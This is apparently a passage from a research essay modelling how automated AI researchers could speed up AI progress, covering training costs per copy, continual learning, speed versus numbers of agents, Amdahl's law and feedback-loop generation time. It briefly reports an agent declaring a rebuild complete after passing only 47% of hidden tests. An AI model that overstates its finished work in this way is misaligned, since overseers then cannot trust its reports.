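| | Training operations per year of research |
|---|---|
| Person, over a 35-year career | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 |
| AI copy, per calendar year | 10^23 |
| AI copy, per year of human-speed work | 2 × 10^21 |

Even when its training is spread over 200,000 copies, the AI needs more training per calendar year of service than a person does. It needs less training per year of work only because each copy does 50 years of work in a calendar year.

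A laboratory cares more about money than operations, and in money the training costs of AI and human researchers are closer than one might expect. Suppose Anthropic spent a quarter of its computing bill of about $40 billion a year on training one model, which it used for a year, and the rest on running AI researchers at the $12,000 a year each calculated earlier. It could run 2.5 million of them, at a training cost of $4,000 each. If only a tenth of those copies did research, but the research budget had to cover all the training, the cost would be $40,000 per researcher. A human researcher's education costs $13,400 per working year, which is between the two.

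Whether training computation per copy falls depends on which model the laboratory uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the computation in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while the number of AI copies that companies could run at a given level of ability grew about 25-fold. If both rates applied to the same model, training computation per copy would fall more than fivefold a year. But most of the 25-fold growth came from reducing the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability, and a laboratory that always moves to the best model gives up much of that saving. If each new model needed as much computation to run as the last, the number of copies would grow only with the supply of chips, about 2.5-fold a year, and training computation per copy would rise 1.8-fold a year.

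### What each copy still has to learn

A new employee needs to learn where things are, which experiments have already failed and what colleagues expect. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, people often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth having. At six months each, a project that takes on 100 people loses 50 person-years of work.

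If AI copies could pass on what they learned, only one of them would have to go through this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, point out that a computer can copy an AI's memory exactly, along with its software. But they caution that an agent may not be able to learn to make good decisions just from a record of another agent's decisions.

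A more basic limitation is that current models' weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly a model's artificial neurons affect one another, and they store what it has learned. Adjusting them to teach the model something new can overwrite what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, contrasts this with the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons and the neocortex changes more slowly.

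An AI researcher can instead keep its experience as text and reread it. At 500,000 tokens a day, six months of work would produce about 60 million tokens. Reading them once would cost about $250 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5, compared with the $375,000 a human researcher would earn in six months. Rereading would be a very cheap way to train a newcomer if the model could take in such a long record and pick out what mattered. In practice, the model would probably rely on a summary, which might leave out details it needed.

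Another advantage of storing lessons as text is that the next model can read them too. Copies of the same model can share lessons directly through changes to their weights, as Genewein and colleagues note, but a successor with different weights would need training on the same experience again.

### Can AI systems learn on the job?

Experts disagreed in 2025 about how long this problem would last. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected it to remain a major obstacle for several years. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thought it might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reports.

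One attempt is Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly in response to new information and others change slowly or hardly at all. A prototype did better than a standard model on tests of language and common sense. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that these results do not solve forgetting. He also thinks companies may be reluctant to use a model that keeps changing, because they rely on it behaving consistently. An AI company that has tested a model for safety would have the same worry.

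Tests in autumn 2026 still showed large gaps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave AI agents 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task had five levels. Later levels built on experience from earlier ones, and an agent had to pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and passed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of tasks and clear about 46% of levels, almost the same as the best system. Such a system might have learned a lot and used it to keep up with harder levels, or it might have learned nothing while the levels stayed about equally hard for it. A fairer test would also give agents the later levels without experience of the earlier ones.

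Other benchmarks include that kind of comparison. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents sequences of 100 tasks, lets them save reusable skills, and compares them with agents that do each task independently. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a version in which the agent forgets everything between attempts at an unfamiliar game. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) hides regularities in its tasks, such as a database's naming conventions, that an agent has to discover through experience, so general knowledge alone isn't enough for a good score.

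*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports the test closest to AI research. Its agents form hypotheses about machine-learning models, write and run code, and choose a final solution within a fixed budget. They then move on to another research task, which makes it possible to compare how earlier work affects their starting point, the ideas they explore and their final results. A laboratory would want to know all three, because experience could help an agent start faster but also make it rely too heavily on methods that worked last time.

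### Counting education twice

The gain from copying an education overlaps with the gain from cheap labour. American graduates earn 71% more than people who only finished secondary school, according to the OECD, and part of that premium compensates them for their years of study. In Jones's model, people go into research only if their extra income covers the cost of their education.

Suppose a forecaster finds that AI labour costs a sixtieth as much as human labour, then multiplies that gain of 60 by 1.8 because AI systems need no schooling. The result, 108, counts part of the saving twice, because the 60 already includes much of what education adds to wages. If human researchers needed no education, more people could do the work, their pay would be lower and AI would be less than 60 times cheaper.

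The 1.8 belongs in a calculation that counts people or research years without using wages. Wages leave out some of the cost of education, because taxpayers fund most schooling. But even adding the full $13,400 a year to the cost of a human researcher would change the ratio by less than 2%, whereas multiplying by 1.8 changes it by 80%. A forecaster can separately count the years a field spends waiting for trained people, unless they have already assumed that the laboratory can buy as much labour as it wants.

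Adding $4,000 for training to the $12,000 for a year of AI work would also count some training costs twice, because the $12,000 is based on list prices, which already cover some training.

### What laboratories would need to report

AI companies could settle much of this by publishing the training cost per useful copy-year:

training cost ÷ (copies doing research × years in service × share of their work that is useful)

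The training cost should include failed and preliminary runs as well as the final one. If training costs $10 billion and 2.5 million copies each work for a full year, all of it useful, the cost per year of useful work is the $4,000 calculated above. If only 250,000 copies do research, the company replaces the model after six months, and half the work is useless, that cost rises to $160,000.

The other missing figure is the time an AI researcher takes to become competent on a new project. A laboratory could measure it by adding several kinds of newcomer to the same project: copies with no information about it, copies with a predecessor's notes, copies with the predecessor's full record, and human researchers. It would record how many hours each worked and how much each cost before producing as much per day as an established team member. Repeating the test with the next model would show how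 much of the experience gained on a project carries over to a new model.

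## What does thinking faster add that more researchers do not?

A hundred researchers working for one year and one researcher working for a hundred years both put in a hundred researcher-years. The lone researcher would usually get further, because she could use each result to decide what to try next.

Suppose every researcher tries one idea a year. The quality of these ideas follows a bell curve centred on the best existing technology, with a standard deviation of 1, so half of them are worse. The best of a hundred ideas tried in the same year improves the technology by about 2.5. A researcher working alone improves it by only 0.4 in an average year, but each new idea builds on the last success.

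| Researchers | Years | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 |

The example assumes that improvements never get harder to find and that every idea can build on the one before. If no idea could, all three arrangements would gain 2.5.

Members of large teams also duplicate one another's work and spend time keeping each other informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how people work with AI, draws on two old rules from computing. Brooks's law holds that the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Amdahl's law holds that the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If a fifth of the job is sequential, 50 workers finish it 4.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than five times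 as fast.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on fast researchers

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might overtake people, an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers ignored minds that think faster than human ones. Hanson replied that the simplest economic models should contain a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. A model that tracked only speed would hold everything else constant.

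Yudkowsky answered with a saying from software management, that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He then imagined that computers running human-level researchers became a hundred times faster. Their owner could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do some of both. The owner would pick whichever gave the fastest progress, so the gain had to be at least as large as speeding up time a hundredfold.

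Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently from their number. Another participant pointed out that an economy usually needs many babies, and nine women can have nine babies in nine months. Similarly, a laboratory with a hundred unrelated problems can give one to each of a hundred researchers. Faster researchers are more useful than additional ones when each discovery depends on the one before.

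Yudkowsky's argument also requires hardware that can turn all of its extra computing power into speed. Today's AI chips can't do this, because they produce far more text in total when they run many copies of a model at once.

### Fifty times as many or fifty times as fast

The growth equation used so far raises all effective labour to the power λ. This undervalues speed. If N researchers all work s times as fast, and so does everything they wait for, the same discoveries happen in the same order in 1/s of the time. The equation should therefore read:

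growth of A = θ s N^λ A^(−β)

With λ = 0.4, a fairly harsh penalty for working in parallel, having 50 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 50^0.4, or about 4.8. Running the original researchers 50 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of up to 50. Matching a 50-fold speedup by adding researchers would take about 17,700 times as many.

| λ | Speed-up from 50 times as many researchers | Speed-up from 50 times the speed |
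|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | up to 50 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | up to 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | up to 50 |
| 1 | 50 | up to 50 |

The true gain from speed is lower than 50 because training runs and other waits don't shorten when researchers think faster.

### How large is λ?

Economists estimate λ by comparing the resources put into research with the new knowledge it produces, which they may measure in patents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2.

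That figure is probably too low for a count of researchers. Studies tend to find higher values when they measure research by labour and lower ones when they use a country's population. Estimates also rise when economists use instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for badly measured inputs. This suggests that measurement errors may be pulling the ordinary estimates towards zero. But Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be typical of all the results economists obtained.

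It is also unclear how well these figures apply to an AI laboratory. Researchers across an economy work on thousands of separate problems, often without knowing what their rivals have tried. A single laboratory can share results immediately, which should raise λ, but it may put far more researchers on the same problem, which should lower it.

Brooks's law implies a penalty for software teams but doesn't give a value for λ. AI agents make λ easier to estimate, because an experimenter can change the size of a team without hiring anybody. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch. The agents chose their own tasks, shared their findings and merged their code without a manager.

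One of the programs was pandoc, which converts documents between formats. A team of 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within 30 minutes, 32 agents took 60 minutes and eight took 90. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore three times as fast, which gives λ = ln 3/ln 16, or about 0.4. A single agent took between two and six hours to reach 30%. The team of 128 was between four and 12 times as fast as that, so λ was between 0.3 and 0.5.

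These are rough figures from one program, and Zhan and colleagues reported the scores only at intervals. Pandoc is also fairly easy to divide, since different agents can work on different formats. The agents had an unusually clear specification, because they only had to reproduce what an existing program did.

Other experiments found smaller benefits. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let a main agent hand out parts of a programming job to assistants. On randomly chosen jobs, this raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four tasks and found an improvement on three. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which most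 resembles AI research.

### When more time doesn't help

The equation assumes that researchers can make good use of extra thinking time. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a machine-learning task on which extra time added little. An agent based on the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for six hours also used 12 agent-hours, but raised the average by 5.4 points.

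In six hours at double speed, the agent could do what takes it twelve hours at normal speed, if its tools and experiments also ran twice as fast. Thinking twice as fast would therefore have helped this agent much less than having a colleague.

The likely reason is that agents get stuck. Lyu and colleagues found that an agent in a long session kept making small edits to the same code without improving it much. Starting a new session with an empty conversation gave faster early progress in every comparison. Similarly, in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents working on a programming-contest problem improved their best score by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget.

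A person who thought for a hundred years would presumably notice that an approach had failed and try another. If AI researchers can't yet do this reliably, running them faster will mostly make them get stuck sooner. Speed gives a 50-fold gain only if the researcher is still making progress after 50 times as much work.

### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is fixed at any value above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. He imagines a factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

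In his model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities, the research resources available and the amount that people know how to use at once. He calls the second quantity parallelisation technology, which includes ways of dividing a problem, simulators that allow many tests at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of agents. If a laboratory can use at most 10,000 researchers at once, adding another 10,000 achieves nothing until it finds a better way to organise them.

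The outcome of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI depends on how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

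To see how much the ceiling matters, suppose that each doubling of the frontier quadruples research labour but also doubles the labour needed to keep up the same pace. Let λ be 0.5 and the first doubling take a year.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of the frontier | Change in pace after each doubling | Time until progress becomes infinite in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 41% faster | 3.4 years |
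| Threefold | 22% faster | 5.4 years |
| Twofold | no change | never |

The estimates of r discussed earlier are therefore not enough to predict an explosion. If r is below 1, software improving itself on fixed hardware will not explode in Trammell's model either. If r is above 1, predicting an explosion also requires an estimate of how quickly the ceiling rises, which nobody has made. Trammell says economists' models have so far left the ceiling out. Forecasts such as the explosion within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation may therefore be too early.

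Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling when AI takes over research, because AI researchers can share what they know easily. He also thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them, so past data may show little sign of a ceiling.

The experiments with agents suggest that the ceiling depends heavily on organisation. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. But when they split the 100 agents into ten separate teams and kept the best result, the score was 8% to 30% higher than the single team's. Zhan and colleagues organised their agents differently and found no such decline on pandoc, though going from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the final score only from 51% to 55%.

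Running more agents and keeping the best result is of limited use. Wang and colleagues show that with N independent attempts, the expected best score is roughly the average plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Going from one attempt to ten adds about 1.5 standard deviations, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. This approach also requires an automatic test that can recognise the best attempt, which many research questions lack.

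Speed is more valuable when a laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers. Once it reaches that limit, running each researcher faster still shortens the thinking time between experiments.

### How fast do AI researchers work?

An AI system's speed relative to a person depends on the task, so a single figure for it can hide differences between tasks. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky said he would expect an early advanced AI to do arithmetic immensely faster than a person, but perhaps to do basic scientific research a bit more slowly.

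The simplest measure of thinking speed is how quickly a model writes. In the tests on financial records described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 16,000 tokens in an average attempt of seven minutes, or 38 tokens a second, including the time it spent using tools. At that rate, it would take 3.6 hours to write the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a day of research. The AI would be about 2.2 times as fast as a person working an eight-hour day.

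An AI researcher can also work around the clock, which is about three times the hours of a very hard-working human researcher who puts in 3,000 a year. Like faster thinking, this saves calendar time, because the same researcher continues the same chain of work overnight. Multiplying 2.2 by three means the AI researcher does about six and a half years of human work in a year.

This estimate is far below the 50-fold speed of Greenblatt and Lifland's imagined company. It is very uncertain, because a day of research might take several times more or fewer than 500,000 tokens.

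Finishing a real task can take an AI much longer than writing the tokens. Suppose half of the attempts fail and a person needs half an hour to check each one. The AI then needs two attempts on average, so a day of human work takes 7.3 hours of AI time plus an hour of checking, which is slightly longer than the person would have taken. A laboratory could avoid most of the delay from failed attempts by running four copies of the AI at once. If they fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds within the first 3.6 hours.

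An agent may also finish quickly because it stops too soon. Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild a database tool called atlas, and it declared the job complete when it passed only 47% of the hidden tests. Adding a one-sentence instruction to first examine the original program thoroughly raised that to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked for longer before stopping and passed 88% without the instruction. Judging these agents by how soon they said they had finished would have favoured the worst of the three results. A fair measure of speed is the time an agent takes to reach a given standard, and some agents never reach it. No model had fully rebuilt any program on the benchmark that included atlas.

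### Speed and copies compete for the same chips

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory before it can write a token. If it runs many copies of the model at once, it can read the weights once and use them to write the next token for every copy. This makes each token cheaper, but each copy has to wait while the chip does the calculations for the others.

Suppose that reading the weights takes ten thousandths of a second, and each copy adds a tenth of a thousandth.

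| Copies on the machine | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,091 |

A single copy running alone on a machine is twice as fast as each of 100 copies sharing it, but its tokens cost about 50 times as much. A company that only wanted cheap tokens would run a thousand copies or more per machine. For research, progress is proportional to sN^λ, where s is the speed of each copy and N is the number of copies, so the best number depends on λ. With λ = 0.4, the laboratory should run 67 copies per machine, each writing 60 tokens a second. With λ = 0.2 it should run 25 faster copies, and with λ = 0.7 it should run 233 slower ones.

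*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) includes a small measurement of this trade-off. With standard software, going from eight agents to 16 raised the total from 109 tokens a second to 126, so the average for each agent fell from 13.6 to 7.8. With improved software, the total rose from 171 to 271 and the average fell only from 21 to 17. If λ were 0.4, eight agents would make faster progress than 16 with the standard software, but 16 would do slightly better with the improved software. The model was tiny and failed many of its tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about the trade-off for frontier models.

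The same reasoning gives the highest price worth paying for speed. If a laboratory has a fixed budget and can run its researchers s times as fast, the faster service is worth buying as long as the price per token rises by less than a factor of:

s^((1−λ)/λ)

With λ = 0.4, it is worth paying up to 2.8 times as much per token for AI researchers that run twice as fast. At that price, each copy costs 5.7 times as much to run, because it also uses twice as many tokens an hour. On the same budget, the laboratory would have fewer than a fifth as many researchers and still make the same progress. With λ = 0.2 it could pay up to 16 times as much per token, but with λ = 0.7 only about 1.3 times.

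A forecaster should not multiply the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed. Estimates such as 20 million AI researchers come from the total number of tokens a company's hardware can produce, and that total falls if the company runs each copy as fast as it can.

### Testing few fast agents against many slow ones

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way.

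The laboratory could measure the value of speed in the same experiment by varying the time as well. It would not need faster chips. An agent that works for 64 hours does what an agent 64 times as fast would do in one hour if its experiments were also 64 times as fast. The equation predicts very different results for groups that use the same number of agent-hours:

| Agents | Hours each | Progress if λ = 0.2 | If λ = 0.4 | If λ = 0.7 |
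|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 34 |
| 64 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 18 |

Progress here is the number of hours a single agent would need to get equally far. If the 64 agents made more progress than the single one, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest they might, the laboratory would learn that its agents can't yet make use of speed. It should repeat the comparison with regular fresh sessions, to see whether long conversations are the cause, and with the 64 agents divided into smaller teams.

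Every group should have the same total compute for experiments, or the test would mix the value of speed with the value of more chips. The laboratory should also record thinking time and experiment time separately, because faster inference would shorten only the thinking. It should test more than one compute budget as well. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tested agents that write code and prove it correct, found that the best balance between longer runs and more attempts changed with total compute.

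A further comparison would give each group the same chips instead of the same number of agent-hours. One group would run a few copies at the highest speed the hardware allows, and the other would run as many copies as fit. Both would have the same deadline, and the fast group would produce fewer tokens in total. If the fast group still made more progress, its speed would more than make up for the lost tokens.

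## Which delays remain however fast the researchers think?

Thinking 50 times as fast speeds up research by less than 50 times, because researchers also spend time waiting. AI labour could remove some of those waits but would hardly affect others.

### What research waits for

The table lists common delays and shows whether AI labour could remove them. The length of a training run comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the biomedical figures from Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, and the chip-making figure from Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

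| Delay | Typical length | Could AI labour shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nights and weekends | 15 hours overnight, 63 over a weekend | Yes, by working through them |
| Handing work to a colleague | Until the colleague is free | Yes, another copy can start at once |
| Hiring | Six months or more before a recruit is useful | Yes, by copying a system that knows the project |
| Review and publication | About four months from submission to decision at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | Yes, if AI systems do the reviewing |
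| Training a frontier model | About three months | Only indirectly, through more efficient methods |
| Collecting data from living things | Many months to breed mice, years to recruit patients | Very little |
| Designing a new chip-making technology | Decades | The design work, but not the building and testing |
| Human approval | 12 to 18 months for a biomedical grant | Only the preparation |

Working through nights and weekends helps short experiments most. Suppose each experiment takes ten hours and its result determines the next one. A human researcher who works weekdays, reading each result at nine in the morning and starting the next run at ten, completes five experiments a week. An AI researcher that reads each result immediately completes nearly 17. For a three-month training run, avoiding a weekend's delay at the end saves only 3% of the time.

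Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running time, that ratio could come from one agent per person running 124 hours a week, or from about three agents per person running only in office hours. The office-hours agents would not save any overnight waiting.

People can also delay a project on purpose. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after an incident with its AI agents. Faster researchers might shorten such a pause by building better safeguards sooner, but someone still has to decide that they are good enough.

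### Amdahl's law

Let a project take time T, and let p be the share of that time that AI makes s times faster. That share now takes pT/s and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If 70% of a project's time is work that becomes 50 times faster and the other 30% is waiting that doesn't change, the whole project becomes 3.2 times faster (1/(0.3 + 0.014)). A project that took ten months now takes three months of waiting and about four days of work. Making the researchers infinitely fast would save only those four days, while halving the waiting would make the project 6.1 times faster than the original.

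| Share of time that AI can't shorten | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the illustrative growth figures used earlier (λ = 0.5 and a workforce growing at 30% a year), ten years of progress would take less than six months if research were 50 times as fast, and nearly five years if it were 3.2 times as fast.

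The p in the formula is a share of calendar time, not of working hours. If a researcher writes up old results while a model trains, automating the writing would save working hours but would not finish the project any sooner. In Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one participant similarly warned that the effect of automation might be much larger or smaller than the share of researchers' hours it replaced.

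### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each as able as the original and 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The company's compute for experiments would grow at the usual pace, and the copies would run on additional hardware.

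Each researcher picked a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would take at the imagined company. They also estimated how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | Time the company would need for normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 |
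| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 |

Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not help enormously. Others said that work is hard to divide among so many colleagues, and that real-world data is slow to collect in fields such as robotics.

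Amdahl's law can convert each estimated project speed-up into the share of the project's time that could not be shortened. If the only change were that people worked 30 times as fast, a speed-up of 1.5 would imply a share of about 66%, and a speed-up of 10 about 7%. Researcher 3 also thought that an eight-month project might take two to seven days, which is at least 35 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast can't achieve that alone, so the copies would have to divide up the work or skip some experiments.

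The researchers may have been thinking of different projects. Five people recruited through the interviewers' professional contacts can't show which project is typical, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. A sample drawn only from companies may therefore lean towards high estimates, although company staff know best how long large experiments take.

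### Research as many tasks

Amdahl's law takes the division of a project as given. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets a laboratory change how it spends its money as AI improves. He treats research as a large number of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them with the same kind of formula as the one used earlier for labour and compute:

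research output = [average of r^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

Here r is the amount of work done on a task, and ρ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and ρ. At ρ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the smallest values. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a project's parts in the same way.

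In Jones's main example, a third of the research budget goes to machines. If they became infinitely productive at their existing tasks, research would be 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. The gain is larger because the laboratory would no longer need to spend anything on the machines' tasks, so it could spend 1.5 times as much on the others, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

The gain is much larger if AI also takes over tasks from people. The next table uses Jones's formula with ρ = −1 and assumes that machines start with half the tasks.

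| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

A laboratory whose AI does half the human tasks can't reach a tenfold speed-up, even if the AI is infinitely productive. If the AI does 80% of them, being ten times as productive is nearly enough to reach that speed-up. Jones therefore thinks that widening the range of tasks AI can do matters more than making it brilliant at a few.

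Jones's evidence for ρ = −1 comes from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median value of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study looked at differences between the people on a team, not between people and machines. Jones also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence against ρ near 1, where a huge improvement in one task would be enough to speed up research greatly, but it doesn't distinguish well between −1 and, say, −0.3.

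Jones expects these delays to vary by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously. Particle physics and drug development depend on experiments. AI research has features of both, since its product is software but researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea.

Reallocating money also helps less with delays than with tasks. A laboratory can use what it saves on programming to hire more people for work that AI can't do, but it can't use the money to make mice mature faster. For waits of a fixed length, the lower figure from Amdahl's law is the better estimate.

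### Could fast researchers redesign the work?

Researchers with plenty of time to think would run different experiments. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop bad runs earlier and use theory to rule out some experiments. By Amdahl's law, the time experiments take to run would still limit the overall speedup, but there would be less of it.

The people in Forethought's interviews disagreed widely about how much this would help. Three of them gave figures for how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with each improvement:

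| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments where possible | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 40 to 200 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Suppose the 30% of time spent waiting in the earlier example is all for experiments. Researcher 5's figures would raise the project's speed-up from 3.2 to between 4.2 and 4.5, and Researcher 1's would raise it to 4.9. Researcher 3's would raise it to at least 46, almost removing the bottleneck. These estimates are probably all too high because the improvements overlap. For example, a better design might avoid an experiment that a bug would have ruined.

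The gains from catching bugs earlier and choosing better experiments may be small, because laboratories already do much of both. They try ideas at small scale first, which removes most bugs before a large run begins. One researcher argued that competent people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another disagreed, arguing that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest and that AI researchers might find more of them.

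Small experiments can also mislead. One interviewee noted that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A lab that tested this method only on small models might have abandoned it. Other work, such as improving the prompts and tools around a finished model, needs no large training run, so the gains could come quickly.

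Stopping failing runs early saves more time the sooner the failure is obvious, but it can't shorten the runs that succeed. If runs take ten days and four ideas in five fail, stopping the failures after two days cuts the average run to 3.6 days and lets the laboratory test 2.8 times as many ideas. If failure becomes obvious only after eight days, the average is 8.4 days and the laboratory can test 1.2 times as many.

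Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison with an imagined slow company, described earlier, gives a more general reason to expect large gains. They argue that if slower researchers would achieve much less, faster ones should achieve much more.

Fixed waits weaken this argument. In the ten-month project with three months of waiting, researchers who thought ten times more slowly would take 73 months, more than seven times as long. Researchers who thought ten times faster would take 3.7 months, which is only 2.7 times as fast. Slow researchers could therefore cripple a laboratory even if fast ones would help it much less. Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison is more persuasive if the fast researchers can keep finding ways to shorten the waits.

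### Generation time

Delays also slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, because an improvement can't speed up research until the laboratory has put it into use. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. An AI system might redesign its own prompts and tools in seconds, but a better method for training models from scratch takes months to produce a better AI researcher.

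With r above 1, technology in the growth equation becomes infinite at a definite date. The equation assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately. In reality each turn of the loop adds a finite amount, so technology could only become infinite by a given date after infinitely many turns. With a generation time of three months, the loop turns four times a year, so technology remains finite at every date.

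The generation time must also shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they all fit into two years, but if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit.

Growth can still accelerate with a fixed generation time. If each generation squares the level of technology, the level goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is faster than any exponential, but the level remains finite at any given time.

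In Eth and Davidson's example of paper-writing AI researchers, software efficiency doubles ever more quickly, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. But if each doubling is one turn of the loop and no turn can take less than a month, efficiency has risen only 64-fold after 7.6 months and then doubles every month, which is still extremely fast.

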